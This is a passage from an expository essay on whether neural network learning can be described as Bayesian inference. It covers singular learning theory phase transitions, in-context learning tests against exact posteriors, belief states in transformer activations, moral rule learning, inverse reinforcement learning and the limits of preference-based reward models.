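The finer solution always fits better, but its weights must be set more precisely, and the penalty for that precision outweighs the better fit until there are about 7,100 examples. Then nearly all the posterior probability shifts to the finer solution within a couple of thousand examples. This is a Bayesian account of how a new distinction can appear abruptly, although the weights could express it all along. The account explains when the posterior favours the finer solution, but it doesn't answer Fodor's question about where hypotheses come from.

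The formula holds for large n and omits constant terms that depend partly on the prior. If those terms added 5 to the finer solution's free energy, the change would come at about 7,650 examples. A more serious problem is that n is the number of examples, while engineers usually train a network on the same examples many times. A jump during training may therefore not be the same event as a jump in the posterior.

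### Pentagons and hexagons

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of jump in a network small enough to analyse mathematically. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The toy network compresses six numbers, only one of which is above zero at a time, into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all six.

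The network's weights assign an arrow in a plane to each input, and in several solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The pentagon uses five inputs and effectively ignores the sixth, while the hexagon uses all six. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a λ of 7. The hexagon has a lower loss of 0.04819, but its λ is higher, at 8.5, because three more weights need exact values.

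When the prior is included, the theory predicts that the posterior will change from the pentagon to the hexagon at 601 examples. Without the prior's contribution, it predicts the change at about 445. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior for ten data sets of each size and saw the change between 600 and 700, so the constant terms matter at these sizes.

They then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting one set of runs near a square. The loss stayed level near one solution, then dropped suddenly as the arrows moved to another, for example from a square to a pentagon. Each drop came with a rise in the estimated λ. They propose that every such jump in training has a corresponding jump in the posterior. Their calculations support this for all the jumps they observed except two, where the evidence was inconclusive.

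The converse fails, because training did not move from the pentagon to the hexagon in any of the runs, although with 1,000 examples the formula favours the hexagon by about 1,700 to 1. A posterior can shift its probability between distant solutions, but SGD has to move the weights there step by step, and the loss may be high in between. Chen and colleagues allow that the move may be possible but very improbable at each step. Either way, someone who used the posterior to infer what a network stuck at the pentagon represents would count six features instead of five.

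The match at 600 to 700 examples is good evidence that the theory describes the posterior, but it doesn't test a trained network. The missing hexagon shows that the posterior can fail the first standard when it is used to predict what a trained network does. On the second standard, a researcher can see the polygons in the weights and estimate λ from them, but this doesn't show that the network computes λ or compares one polygon with another. The theory comes closest to meeting the third standard, because it explains why a more complex solution should take over only after a simpler one, but this explanation applies only where a network's training follows the posterior.

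### From the toy model to transformers

Researchers have since applied these methods to transformers. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), changes in λ during training correspond to qualitative changes in a model's behaviour, and researchers have used the approach on language models with up to 100 million weights. Hennick and De Baerdemacker estimated λ at only 32 for a language model of nominally one million weights. If every weight had needed an exact value, λ would have been about 500,000.

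At some solutions of the toy model, the estimator Chen and colleagues used gave negative values, which are impossible for the true λ, although it still ranked the solutions correctly. They could also derive λ exactly for the model's main solutions and predict a jump before looking for it. But an estimate made while a transformer trains can show that something has changed without letting researchers predict what the network will do next.

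The link between the theory and ordinary training is also incomplete. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) considers singular learning theory a useful guide to how structure develops in networks, but notes that most of the theory's results concern Bayesian inference and that SGD doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) points out that exact Bayesian inference isn't feasible in practice. Its mathematics requires sufficiently smooth functions, so networks with activations such as ReLUs would need a separate theory.

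*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes a proposal to get around these problems by treating the neighbourhood of each point that training passes through as its own Bayesian model. This lets researchers apply the theory to a network trained in the usual way. But this method describes the surroundings of the solution that training found, so it can't by itself explain why training went there rather than elsewhere.

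### Chess concepts that nobody supplied

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew in advance what there was to learn, whether odd and even digits or six separate inputs. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself without human supervision, and it may have formed concepts that no human player had.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero. They tested whether people could learn these concepts by giving four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them, and the grandmasters became better at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that people don't yet have but could learn.

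This is good evidence that training can produce useful concepts that nobody supplied. Four players are too few to estimate how much other experts would gain. Better play also doesn't prove that the grandmasters acquired AlphaZero's own grouping, because a simpler rule might lead to the same moves in those positions.

The experiment doesn't show that any of the three standards is met, since finding and teaching a concept doesn't require a Bayesian model of it. But the result would be difficult for such a model to explain. Suppose that a player learns a concept from four positions with eight plausible moves in each, and that the concept always picks the right move. Each position then gives the concept an advantage of at most 3 bits over guessing, or 12 bits in total. If the concept took 30 bits to write in the player's existing vocabulary, four positions would be far too few to make it more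 probable than guessing. A Bayesian model of a player who learned that quickly would therefore need primitives that express the concept in fewer bits, and the modeller would have to choose them without looking at AlphaZero's concept first.

### Comparing categories by compression and meaning

Concepts that nobody specified can also be studied by measuring what a grouping saves and what it loses. Suppose a shelter has equal numbers of two kinds of cat, weighing 4 and 6 kg, and two kinds of dog, weighing 10 and 40 kg. Someone who hears only an animal's category guesses that category's average weight.

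| Grouping | Bits per animal | Average squared error in weight |
|---|---|---|
| All animals together | 0 | 213 |
| Cats and dogs | 1 | 113 |
| Large dogs and everything else | 0.81 | 4.7 |
| Four separate kinds | 2 | 0 |

"Large dogs and everything else" beats "cats and dogs" on both measures for predicting weight, but "cats and dogs" would be much better for predicting whether an animal will bark. How much meaning a grouping preserves therefore depends on what one wants to know.

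*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) applies this kind of trade-off to language models and people. In its example, someone hears about a large brown Labrador barking loudly near a playground and remembers a "big scary dog near kids". The shorter version loses the breed and colour but keeps what probably matters most. The paper measures how much the categories compress information and how efficiently they are arranged among the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. It describes these measures as a proxy that shows where models and people converge or diverge, and says that they don't capture every aspect of human conceptual abstraction.

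Such a comparison has a Bayesian reading. Choosing the grouping with the lowest sum of bits and weighted error is much like choosing the hypothesis with the highest posterior, where the bits correspond to the prior and the error to the likelihood. But the modeller needs a basis for setting the weight on error, because a learner that keeps fine distinctions looks wasteful if the weight is low enough and sensible if it is high enough. A score for finished categories also doesn't show how either learner formed them or whether the learner computed anything like the score, so it can't meet the second or third standard. To meet the first, a modeller would have to fix the weight using one set of categories and then predict how the same learner groups a different set.

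## Testing the predictions and internal states of a trained network

The comparisons between training and a posterior over functions concerned learning that changes a network's weights. In-context learning happens after training, when a language model picks up a new task from examples in its prompt (the text it receives as input). Researchers can test whether each new example changes the model's forecasts as it would change a posterior predictive.

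A network's use of its prompt can approximate Bayesian inference even if the training method that set its weights is nothing like Bayesian inference. Suppose engineers train a network on many sequences of coin tosses, each from a different coin whose bias (its probability of heads) is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After k heads in n tosses, the ideal forecast for heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2), as it was for the coin learner in Putnam's argument. As with Lake and colleagues' distilled networks, training on log loss should bring the network's forecasts close to the ideal ones.

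### A prompt as evidence about a latent concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that language models learn from prompts in this way. In their example, a prompt consists of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the unfinished "Marie Curie was". The language model GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, although nobody explicitly trained it to learn from lists of examples.

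The theory supposes that every training document has a latent concept, such as "short biography", which governs what tends to follow what. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. Applied to a prompt, the same inference gives

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all concepts. As the examples accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the concept that they share.

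Prompts don't look like training documents. In a biography, an occupation often follows "German", but "Mahatma Gandhi", which might follow it in a prompt, hardly ever does. According to the theorem, if each example's evidence for the right concept outweighs the distortion from these odd transitions, then with enough examples the model's most probable answer will still be the best one. Suppose an example favours the right concept over a rival by 2 bits on average, and the transition can favour the rival by at most 0.5 bits. The right concept then gains at least 1.5 bits per example, and ten examples typically give it odds of about 33,000 to one or better. If the transition could favour the rival by 3 bits, the theorem would not guarantee the best answer.

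The proof also assumes that the model matches the distribution of its training text exactly, and that this text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which move between unobserved states and produce symbols as they go. The concept behind the prompt must be one that the training distribution allows, and it must give every transition between hidden states a nonzero probability. The marker between examples must not strongly favour one concept over another, and the examples must begin roughly the way text after such a marker does.

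Real text and real networks don't meet these conditions exactly, so the theorem shows how in-context learning could arise in an ideal predictor, not that any particular language model works this way. In experiments on artificial text, small networks learned from their prompts, and they needed the latent concepts in the training text to do so. But larger networks were better at in-context learning even at the same training loss, which a theory of the training distribution alone can't explain.

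### Comparing forecasts with an exact posterior

Researchers can test a network directly if they choose tasks for which they can calculate the ideal forecast:

1. Choose a family of data sources and a prior over it, such as coins with uniformly distributed biases.
2. Train the network on many sequences, drawing a new source for each.
3. Fix the weights, and compute the exact posterior predictive for new sequences.
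4. Measure the gap between the network's forecasts and the exact ones, in bits.

In such a task, the experimenter controls every condition and knows what an ideal predictor would do. After three heads in four tosses of the coins above, the ideal forecast is a 0.667 probability of heads on the next toss. If a network predicted 0.75 instead, its log loss would be 0.025 bits higher on average.

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained one transformer on coins with uniformly distributed biases and another on coins whose bias was always 0.2 or 0.8. Under the second prior, three heads in four tosses make a bias of 0.8 sixteen times as probable as 0.2, so the ideal forecast for the next toss is a 0.765 probability of heads. Over 256 tosses of coins with these two biases, the second transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the first's. The difference between the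 exact Bayesian predictors for the two priors was 2.290 bits, so each network had evidently learned the prior it was trained on.

In a harder task, the networks had to discover an unlabelled structure. The task was like predicting sequences of sixteen made-up words for dogs, each standing for one of two sizes and one of eight breeds. The sizes follow one pattern over time and the breeds follow another, and the words change their meanings in every sequence. A learner who works out which words share a size or a breed can predict much better than one who treats them as sixteen unrelated labels. The table shows each predictor's extra loss per symbol, after 1,024 symbols, relative to one that knew everything about the source.

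| Predictor | Extra loss in bits |
|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian, knows that each symbol is a pair | 0.038 |
| Eight-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Exact Bayesian, treats the symbols as unrelated | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.134 and 0.143 |

The eight-layer networks, which also trained for longer, performed almost as well as a Bayesian learner with the concept of a pair. The two-layer networks did slightly worse than a Bayesian learner without that concept.

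Testing whether a network and a Bayesian predictor make similar errors is more informative than testing whether they match on familiar data, since they could match for many reasons. In another test, Feder and Urbanke used pairs with a fixed, known code during training, then scrambled the code. This made the Bayesian predictor's assumption that the two parts of each symbol follow independent patterns false, and more data can't correct it. In one version of the test, the predictor's eventual extra loss was 2.24 bits per symbol in theory. After 1,024 symbols, the extra loss was 2.30 bits for the exact predictor and 2.31 for the two-layer transformer.

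Of the three standards set out at the start, this clearly meets the one for predicting behaviour, because the prior was fixed in advance and the test data were of a new kind. As Wu argues, though, correct predictions alone can't explain where the concept came from. Here, the experimenters had designed sequences that rewarded learning about pairs.

### The variety of the training tasks

If a network's prior is the distribution of its training tasks, a prompt can only select among tasks the network was trained on. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested this with linear rules. Each rule multiplies eight input numbers by eight hidden weights and adds the products, with some noise. A prompt gives up to sixteen examples of inputs and outputs, and the transformer predicts each output from the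 examples before it.

The researchers drew a limited number of rules from a bell curve and used only those for training. They compared the transformer with two exact Bayesian predictors. One has a narrow prior, which divides probability equally among the training rules. The other has a broad prior, the bell curve itself, which covers every linear rule.

A version with a single input shows how much the prior matters. Suppose the training rules are "multiply by 1" and "multiply by −1", the noise has variance 0.25, and the prompt contains four examples in which an input of 1 gives an output of 2. The narrow prior allows only the two training rules, and "multiply by 1" fits far better, so the forecast for another input of 1 is 1.00. Under a broad prior on the multiplier, with mean 0 and variance 1, the forecast is 1.88.

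With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer closely matched the predictor with the narrow prior and did badly on new rules. As the number of rules increased, its forecasts moved towards those of the broad prior. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, giving the transformer more examples of each rule brought its forecasts closer to the narrow prior's. Above the threshold, more examples brought them closer to the broad prior's, even though forecasts based on the narrow prior would have had a lower training loss.

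Raventós and colleagues tested whether imprecise memory of so many training rules could explain the transformer's results. They built a Bayesian predictor that blurred each training rule into a small bell curve, and chose the amount of blurring that worked best on new rules. The transformer still did better than this predictor on new rules.

The learning that the title calls "non-Bayesian" is non-Bayesian only relative to the narrow prior. The transformer's forecasts approached those that are exactly Bayesian under the broad prior. This match is informative because the researchers specified the broad prior before they saw the network's answers, whereas some prior could be found afterwards to fit any behaviour. The experiment refutes the idea that a network's prior must be the list of tasks in its training data. Above the threshold, the network predicts as if its hypothesis space contained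 all linear rules, including ones it had never seen. The architecture and the training method presumably supplied the rest of the prior, much as they favoured simple functions in the experiments by Mingard and colleagues.

The new rules were still linear with eight inputs, so the network had not learned a new kind of task. Raventós and colleagues also leave open what the result means for language, because nobody knows how to divide a large collection of text into tasks and count them.

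Wurgaft and others (2025), as Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) recount in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, later extended the comparison to other sources, including draws of balls from urns. Carroll and others (2025) followed networks through training on linear rules. When the number of rules was intermediate, a network first approached the broad prior and later moved to the narrow one, so the prior that describes such a network depends on when its training stops.

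### Delayed generalisation

A network can also fit its training data long before it suddenly begins to generalise, which researchers call grokking. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (Qchohi and Rossi, 2026) studies grokking during in-context learning, using arithmetic with remainders. Each task has two hidden numbers, a and b, and the prompt gives examples of x, y and the remainder when ax + by is divided by a fixed number.

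Suppose the fixed number is 7. In the first example, x = 1 and y = 1 give 5. In the second, x = 2 and y = 1 give 0. Increasing x by one changed the remainder from 5 to 0, which is the same as adding 2, so a is 2 and b is 3. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior starts with 49 possible pairs, or 5.6 bits of uncertainty. The first example leaves 7 pairs, or 2.8 bits, and the second leaves one.

Qchohi and Rossi measured a different kind of uncertainty, which is how much predictions disagree across plausible settings of the network's weights. They approximated the posterior over the weights in two ways. The disagreement fell sharply around the time the network began to generalise. It was low in networks trained on 256 or 512 tasks, which could also solve tasks they hadn't trained on. An engineer can compute the disagreement without knowing the correct answers, so it may be a useful sign that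 a network has started to generalise.

Disagreement between weight settings does not measure uncertainty about a and b. As the researchers added examples to a prompt, this disagreement first rose and then fell, while accuracy improved throughout. The exact learner's uncertainty about the rule can only fall in this task. Anyone who reports that a network's uncertainty fell should therefore specify whether it was uncertainty about the weights or about the task in the prompt.

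### Descriptions in words

People often describe a task to a language model instead of giving examples. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, treat a description as a prior and ask how many examples would reduce the prediction error by the same amount. Their tasks were linear rules with five inputs, and a description indicated the approximate weights.

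For an exact Bayesian predictor, a very specific description is worth about 106 examples if it is certain to be about the right task. If there is a one-in-ten chance that it is about some other task, it is worth fewer than 5. This rises to about 84 further examples once the predictor has seen 100 examples, which help to show whether the description applies.

Transformers trained on these tasks came close to the exact predictor. In the worst case, a reliable description helped the networks as much as 14.3 examples did, compared with 16.1 for the exact predictor. Networks trained with one irrelevant description in ten continued to discount descriptions even when every one was relevant. When the prompt had no examples, it contained no evidence that the descriptions had become more reliable.

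Nguyen and colleagues also tested pretrained language models, using prompts that stated how specific and reliable each description was. When the models answered directly, they all used highly specific descriptions far less than a Bayesian predictor would. When they could reason before answering, most closely matched the Bayesian predictor's error. This match doesn't show that the forecasts they make without reasoning follow a posterior, because a model that reasons can work through the calculation in its own text.

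### Comparing the next forecast with later ones

The exact comparison requires a known prior, which is seldom available for a pretrained language model. Another test assumes only that the order of the observations doesn't matter. A learner's forecasts should then form a martingale, meaning today's forecast equals the expected value of tomorrow's.

After three heads in four tosses, a learner with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 4/6, or 0.667. If the next toss is heads, the forecast rises to 5/7, or 0.714. If it is tails, the forecast falls to 4/7, or 0.571. Weighted by their probabilities, these average

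0.667 × 0.714 + 0.333 × 0.571 = 0.667

Suppose that a language model also gives 0.667, but would give 0.8 after another head and 0.6 after a tail. Weighted by the model's own probabilities for the next toss, its average forecast for tomorrow is 0.733. Simulating one more toss would therefore raise its forecast on average, without any new data.

A language model can generate the imaginary tosses itself, which makes the test practical:

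1. Give the model a series of observations.
2. Have it continue the series many times.
3. Check whether the average outcome stays the same from the first generated observation to the last.
4. Check whether each generated outcome is as strongly related to distant outcomes as to the next one.
5. Compare the results with the range that a real Bayesian model produces in the same procedure.

The fourth step matters because an imaginary head is evidence about the coin, so it should raise the probability of heads by the same amount for the next toss and the tenth.

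Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran this test on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. When given 50 tosses, most models stayed within the Bayesian range for the next 25 they generated, though GPT-4 was the main exception. They left that range more often when they generated 100 tosses. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version of the test written in words, about whether patients had a symptom and a disease.

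Uncertainty about the coin should also shrink at a known rate with more tosses. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few tosses. Mistral and the largest version of GPT-3 came closest to the Bayesian rate.

The paper concludes that in-context learning in language models isn't Bayesian. This is a reasonable conclusion for data whose order doesn't matter. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, a predictor that treats every order alike is, under mild conditions, equivalent to a Bayesian model with some prior, so failing the test counts against all such priors at once. But a Bayesian who suspects that the coin changes over time may properly give different forecasts for the next toss and the tenth. Language models are trained on few long lists of coin tosses and many texts in which order matters, so a model may be treating the tosses as data whose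 order matters too. As with the linear rules, the result shows only that the model isn't Bayesian under a particular set of assumptions.

Occasional lapses could also explain some of the failures on long sequences. If a model has a one per cent chance of going wrong at each toss, the chance of at least one error is 22 per cent over 25 tosses and 63 per cent over 100. Falck and colleagues expected this problem, so they concentrated on short sequences and removed outliers. All the models they tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

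Passing the test doesn't prove that a predictor is Bayesian about the coin either. For example, a predictor could start with a 0.5 probability of heads and move its forecast a fifth of the way towards each new result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its forecasts would always form a martingale. Yet it would forecast 0.48 after heads then tails, and 0.52 after tails then heads, although both orders carry the same information about a coin with a fixed bias.

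### Recovering a belief from generated sequences

A single forecast reveals little about the belief behind it. Someone who is certain that a coin has a bias of two thirds gives heads a probability of 0.667. The learner with the uniform prior gives the same probability after three heads in four tosses, but is still very uncertain about the bias.

Aswadi and colleagues distinguish such beliefs with a method called predictive Monte Carlo. They give a trained transformer a prompt, let it generate a long continuation, and calculate the share of heads in the whole sequence. This share is one estimate of the coin's bias. The estimates from many continuations form a distribution that approximates the network's posterior. Starting from an empty prompt recovers its prior.

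The method works because the network bases each prediction on the tosses it has already generated. An early run of heads makes later heads more probable, so the proportion of heads settles at a different value in each continuation. For a learner certain that the bias is 0.667, the proportion would settle near 0.667 in every long continuation. For the learner with the uniform prior, about 19 per cent of long continuations would contain more tails than heads.

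For a transformer trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases, the recovered prior was close to uniform. After a prompt with 5 heads in 32 tosses, the recovered posterior closely followed the exact one, which is centred on 0.18. The method also worked for urns, linear rules and chains in which each symbol depends on the one before. With only a few training tasks, the recovered priors matched those tasks. With more tasks, the posteriors moved from the narrow prior towards the broad one. As in the earlier finding, networks approached the broad prior during training and then returned to the narrow one.

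When a transformer trained on eight linear rules received a prompt based on a new rule, the recovered posterior matched neither prior's prediction. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether the network's posterior really differed from both predictions or the method had failed. The method is valid only if the network's forecasts eventually stop depending on the order of the data, which is hard to verify. The researchers also don't know whether the method works on language models. The drift that Falck and colleagues found in longer sequences is a reason for doubt, because the method depends on long continuations.

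### Looking for beliefs in the activations

The tests so far use only a network's outputs. To find out whether it represents a posterior internally, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers it computes from an input.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used sequences from hidden Markov models. One of their simplest examples repeats a cycle of three symbols: a 0, a 1, and then a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle has to infer the current position. After each symbol, the updated belief is

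new P(state j) = Σ P(state i) × P(symbol, move to j | state i) / P(symbol)

where the sum runs over the states i in which the source might have been. At the start, each position has a probability of one third. If the observer sees a 1, it was either the fixed 1, with a weight of 1/3, or the random digit, with a weight of 1/6. The random digit therefore comes next with a probability of two thirds.

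| Symbols seen | Fixed 0 comes next | Fixed 1 comes next | Random digit comes next | Forecast that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first and third rows give the same forecast for the next symbol but different beliefs, which lead to different forecasts further ahead. A predictor that kept only its current forecast would lose information needed for later forecasts.

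With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For one source, called Mess3, the possible beliefs form an intricate fractal. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next symbol from this source, without showing it the hidden states. They then computed the exact belief for every input and used linear regression to look for it in the 64 activations that the final layer produced at each position:

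belief ≈ W × activations + c

Here W is a table of coefficients and c is a constant for each state. The recovered beliefs reproduced the fractal. This pattern emerged gradually during training and also appeared when the researchers fitted the regression to 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs to different inputs and refitted the regression, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression had not created the fractal out of arbitrary activations.

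For another source, 36 beliefs were possible, and many of them gave the same forecast for the next symbol. The layers together preserved the whole pattern, though the final layer alone did not. Distances between the recovered beliefs had an R² of 0.95 with distances between the exact beliefs, but only 0.31 with distances between forecasts of the next symbol. So the network distinguished between beliefs even when they gave the same forecast for the next symbol.

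This is much better evidence for an internal posterior than matching outputs, but finding information in a system doesn't show that the system uses it, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas warned about decoders. An experimenter could test whether the network uses the information by changing the activations that correspond to a belief and seeing whether the forecasts change as the new belief requires. Locating a posterior also doesn't show that the network stores a prior and a likelihood and multiplies them.

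Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, make a related theoretical argument for another architecture, which updates a running summary of its input. They show that a simplified version can hold exactly the estimate a Bayesian observer would compute for certain sources with known parameters. They also prove that training leads to ideal forecasts for such sources in the long run, but they assume that training finds the best possible weights, which it may not do in practice.

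### Why this is harder for photographs and text

Shai and colleagues needed the correct belief for every input to fit the regression, and they could compute these beliefs only because they had built the source. Nobody knows the hidden states that generate natural text or photographs of animals, or even whether there is one correct set of them. Predictive Monte Carlo doesn't need the correct beliefs, but a researcher still has to choose what to calculate from each continuation, such as the share of heads.

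A researcher could propose a set of hidden states for real data, compute beliefs about them and look for those beliefs in a network. A failure might mean only that the proposal was wrong. A success would also be ambiguous. In the three-symbol source, for example, someone could double the cycle to six states by labelling alternate rounds "odd" and "even". The source would produce the same strings, and an observer could never tell from the symbols which kind of round it was in. The observer would always give each label a probability of one half, so the belief in each of the six states would be half the belief in one of the original three. If a linear map recovered the original beliefs perfectly, another would recover all six too, although the network had learned nothing about odd and even rounds.

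To test whether a classifier of cats and dogs can represent a posterior, one could generate artificial pictures from known ears, pupils and snouts, compute the exact posterior for "cat", and look for it in the network's activations. But a network trained on real photographs may group animals by features that nobody thought to put in the artificial pictures, so this test would not show what that network represents.

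## Describing the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes

A classifier can be uncertain whether an animal is a cat or a dog, and can get it wrong, because the answer doesn't depend on its output. It is less obvious that a system can be uncertain about whether an outcome is acceptable. Suppose the manager of an animal shelter has a rule about which animals may share a room, and the engineers who write the shelter's software haven't seen it. The software can be uncertain about her rule, and the choices she approves are evidence about it. If she hasn't made up her mind, there is no rule yet to be uncertain about, and she will set the boundary by deciding. The engineers can also set a boundary themselves by writing a goal into the software.

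The case for a Bayesian description is strongest when someone else has drawn the boundary and the learner has to work out where it lies.

### Learning how far a rule extends

Many moral rules forbid people to cause a harm but don't require them to prevent it. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, explains how people learn such distinctions using the size principle, which favours the smallest hypothesis that fits the examples. A rule against causing a harm covers fewer cases than a rule against causing or allowing it, so violations in which somebody caused the harm favour the narrower rule. According to a summary in *Learning social rules* (2016), people in the experiments who had seen such violations applied the rule to other harmful acts but not to failures to prevent harm.

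However, a single violation was enough for people to infer the narrower rule. If the broader rule covers twice as many cases, one example favours the narrower rule by only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people have learned from earlier rules what rules are usually like. They taught some participants three rules against allowing an outcome and others three rules against producing an outcome. Those who had learned rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing one. Three such rules had a stronger effect than one. A learner who starts with a flat prior over the share of rules that forbid allowing an outcome would behave similarly. After one such rule, the learner would give a probability of 2/3 that the next rule forbids allowing an outcome, and after three, 4/5.

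Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether people use the size of a group to infer whom a rule covers. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, most often divided between two invented groups. Four members of one group wore a ribbon or a hat, and a video labelled each as breaking a rule. Members of the other group wore the same item just as often, but the video didn't single them out. The adults then judged whether a member of the other group who wore the item was also breaking the rule.

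If the rule covers only a group that makes up a fifth of the island, each example is five times as probable as under a rule for everyone, so four examples favour the narrow rule by 5⁴, or 625 to 1. The table compares this model's predictions with the share of answers that extended the rule to the other group.

| Group's share of the island | Even prior | Adults' answers | Even prior, discounted evidence |
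|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The answers moved in the direction the model predicts, but by much less. Partington and colleagues conclude that people follow Bayesian inference with a prior that favours rules that apply to everyone. If the shares of answers reflect people's posteriors, no single prior can explain them, because the prior odds would have to be about 240 to 1 for the smallest group and about 2 to 1 for the group that made up 80 per cent. The last column keeps an even prior and counts the four violations as 0.6 of an independent example. This fits well except when the island has only one group. Perhaps people suspected that the experimenters had chosen the examples from one group on purpose. But 0.6 is just the value that fits these answers, so it would need testing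 on new data.

The researchers also tested 120 children. When the group made up a fifth of the island's population, children aged five and six extended the rule to the other group in 66 per cent of their answers, and those aged seven and eight did so in 38 per cent.

Everyone in these experiments was trying to discover a rule that the islanders supposedly already had. A person can become nearly certain that an island forbids hats without thinking there is anything wrong with wearing them.

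### Inferring what somebody wants from what they do

A learner can also infer what people want from their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, that would explain the behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir published a Bayesian version in 2007. In its common form, the posterior is

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

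P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ(s, b)), summed over the available actions b

Here R is a candidate reward function, and Q(s, a) is the total reward a person can expect if they take action a in situation s and then act as well as possible under R. The number α represents how reliably the person chooses the best action.

Suppose a worker takes a terrier to the dog run, although the cat room is nearer. If she wants to keep the cats safe, the run is worth 2 and the cat room 0. If she wants to save a walk, the cat room is worth 1 and the run 0. With α = 1, she would choose the run with probability 0.88 under the first reward function and 0.27 under the second. Starting from even odds, her choice raises the probability that she cares about safety to 0.77. Three such choices raise it to 0.97.

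These figures depend on the assumption that she tends to choose what she wants. With α = −1 and every reward multiplied by −1, the formula gives the same probabilities but describes someone who wants the opposite and reliably fails to get it. In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this problem and showed that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve it. Most people would immediately dismiss the second description, and probably rightly, but they would be relying on what they already believe about people, not on the worker's choices.

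### Scores without a zero

Developers of language models often ask people to choose the better of two outputs. They then train a reward model, a network that gives each output a score r, so that

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

For example, let a be leaving a cat alone in a dog run and b be putting a terrier in with the cats. If their scores are 1.5 and −0.5, the difference is 2, and the model gives a probability of 0.88 that a person will prefer a. The log loss is 0.18 bits if the person prefers a and 3.07 bits if they prefer b. In the second case, training moves the scores closer together.

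The comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predictions, but it can change which outcomes score above zero.

| Change to every score | Cat alone in the run | Terrier in with the cats | P(first preferred) | Scores above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.88 | First only |
| Add 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | Both |
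| Subtract 2 | −0.5 | −2.5 | 0.88 | Neither |

No number of comparisons between outcomes can show which ones are acceptable, because people might rank a hundred outcomes consistently whether they find all of them acceptable or none.

To find the boundary, the developers have to ask a different question, such as whether each outcome is acceptable on its own. Suppose 73 per cent of people accept leaving the cat alone, and the probability of accepting an outcome is σ(r − t), where r is the outcome's score and t is the threshold. With the original scores, t is then 0.5, and the model predicts that 27 per cent will accept putting the terrier in with the cats. The developers can test this prediction, which could fail if people consider different things when they compare outcomes than when they judge each one alone. They would still have to decide what share of people must accept an outcome before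 the system may bring it about, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

### What a probability of 0.6 describes

Suppose that a reward model gives a probability of 0.6 that people prefer one way of housing a dog to another. Every annotator might waver between the two. Or 60 per cent of them might always prefer the first and the rest always the second. It is also possible that all the annotators agree and the model simply hasn't had enough data to learn which option they prefer. Asking the same people again, and comparing different people, would distinguish these cases:

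| What the 0.6 describes | Same person answers alike twice | Two people answer alike |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody wavers | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| The population is split | 1 | 0.52 |
| Everybody agrees, but the model doesn't know on what | 1 | 1 |

A data set with one answer per comparison usually can't show whether individual annotators waver or disagree with each other. More answers from a population split 60 to 40 would make the model's estimate of the split more precise, but would not move the predicted probability towards 0 or 1. The uncertainty about the next annotator's answer would stay at 0.97 bits.

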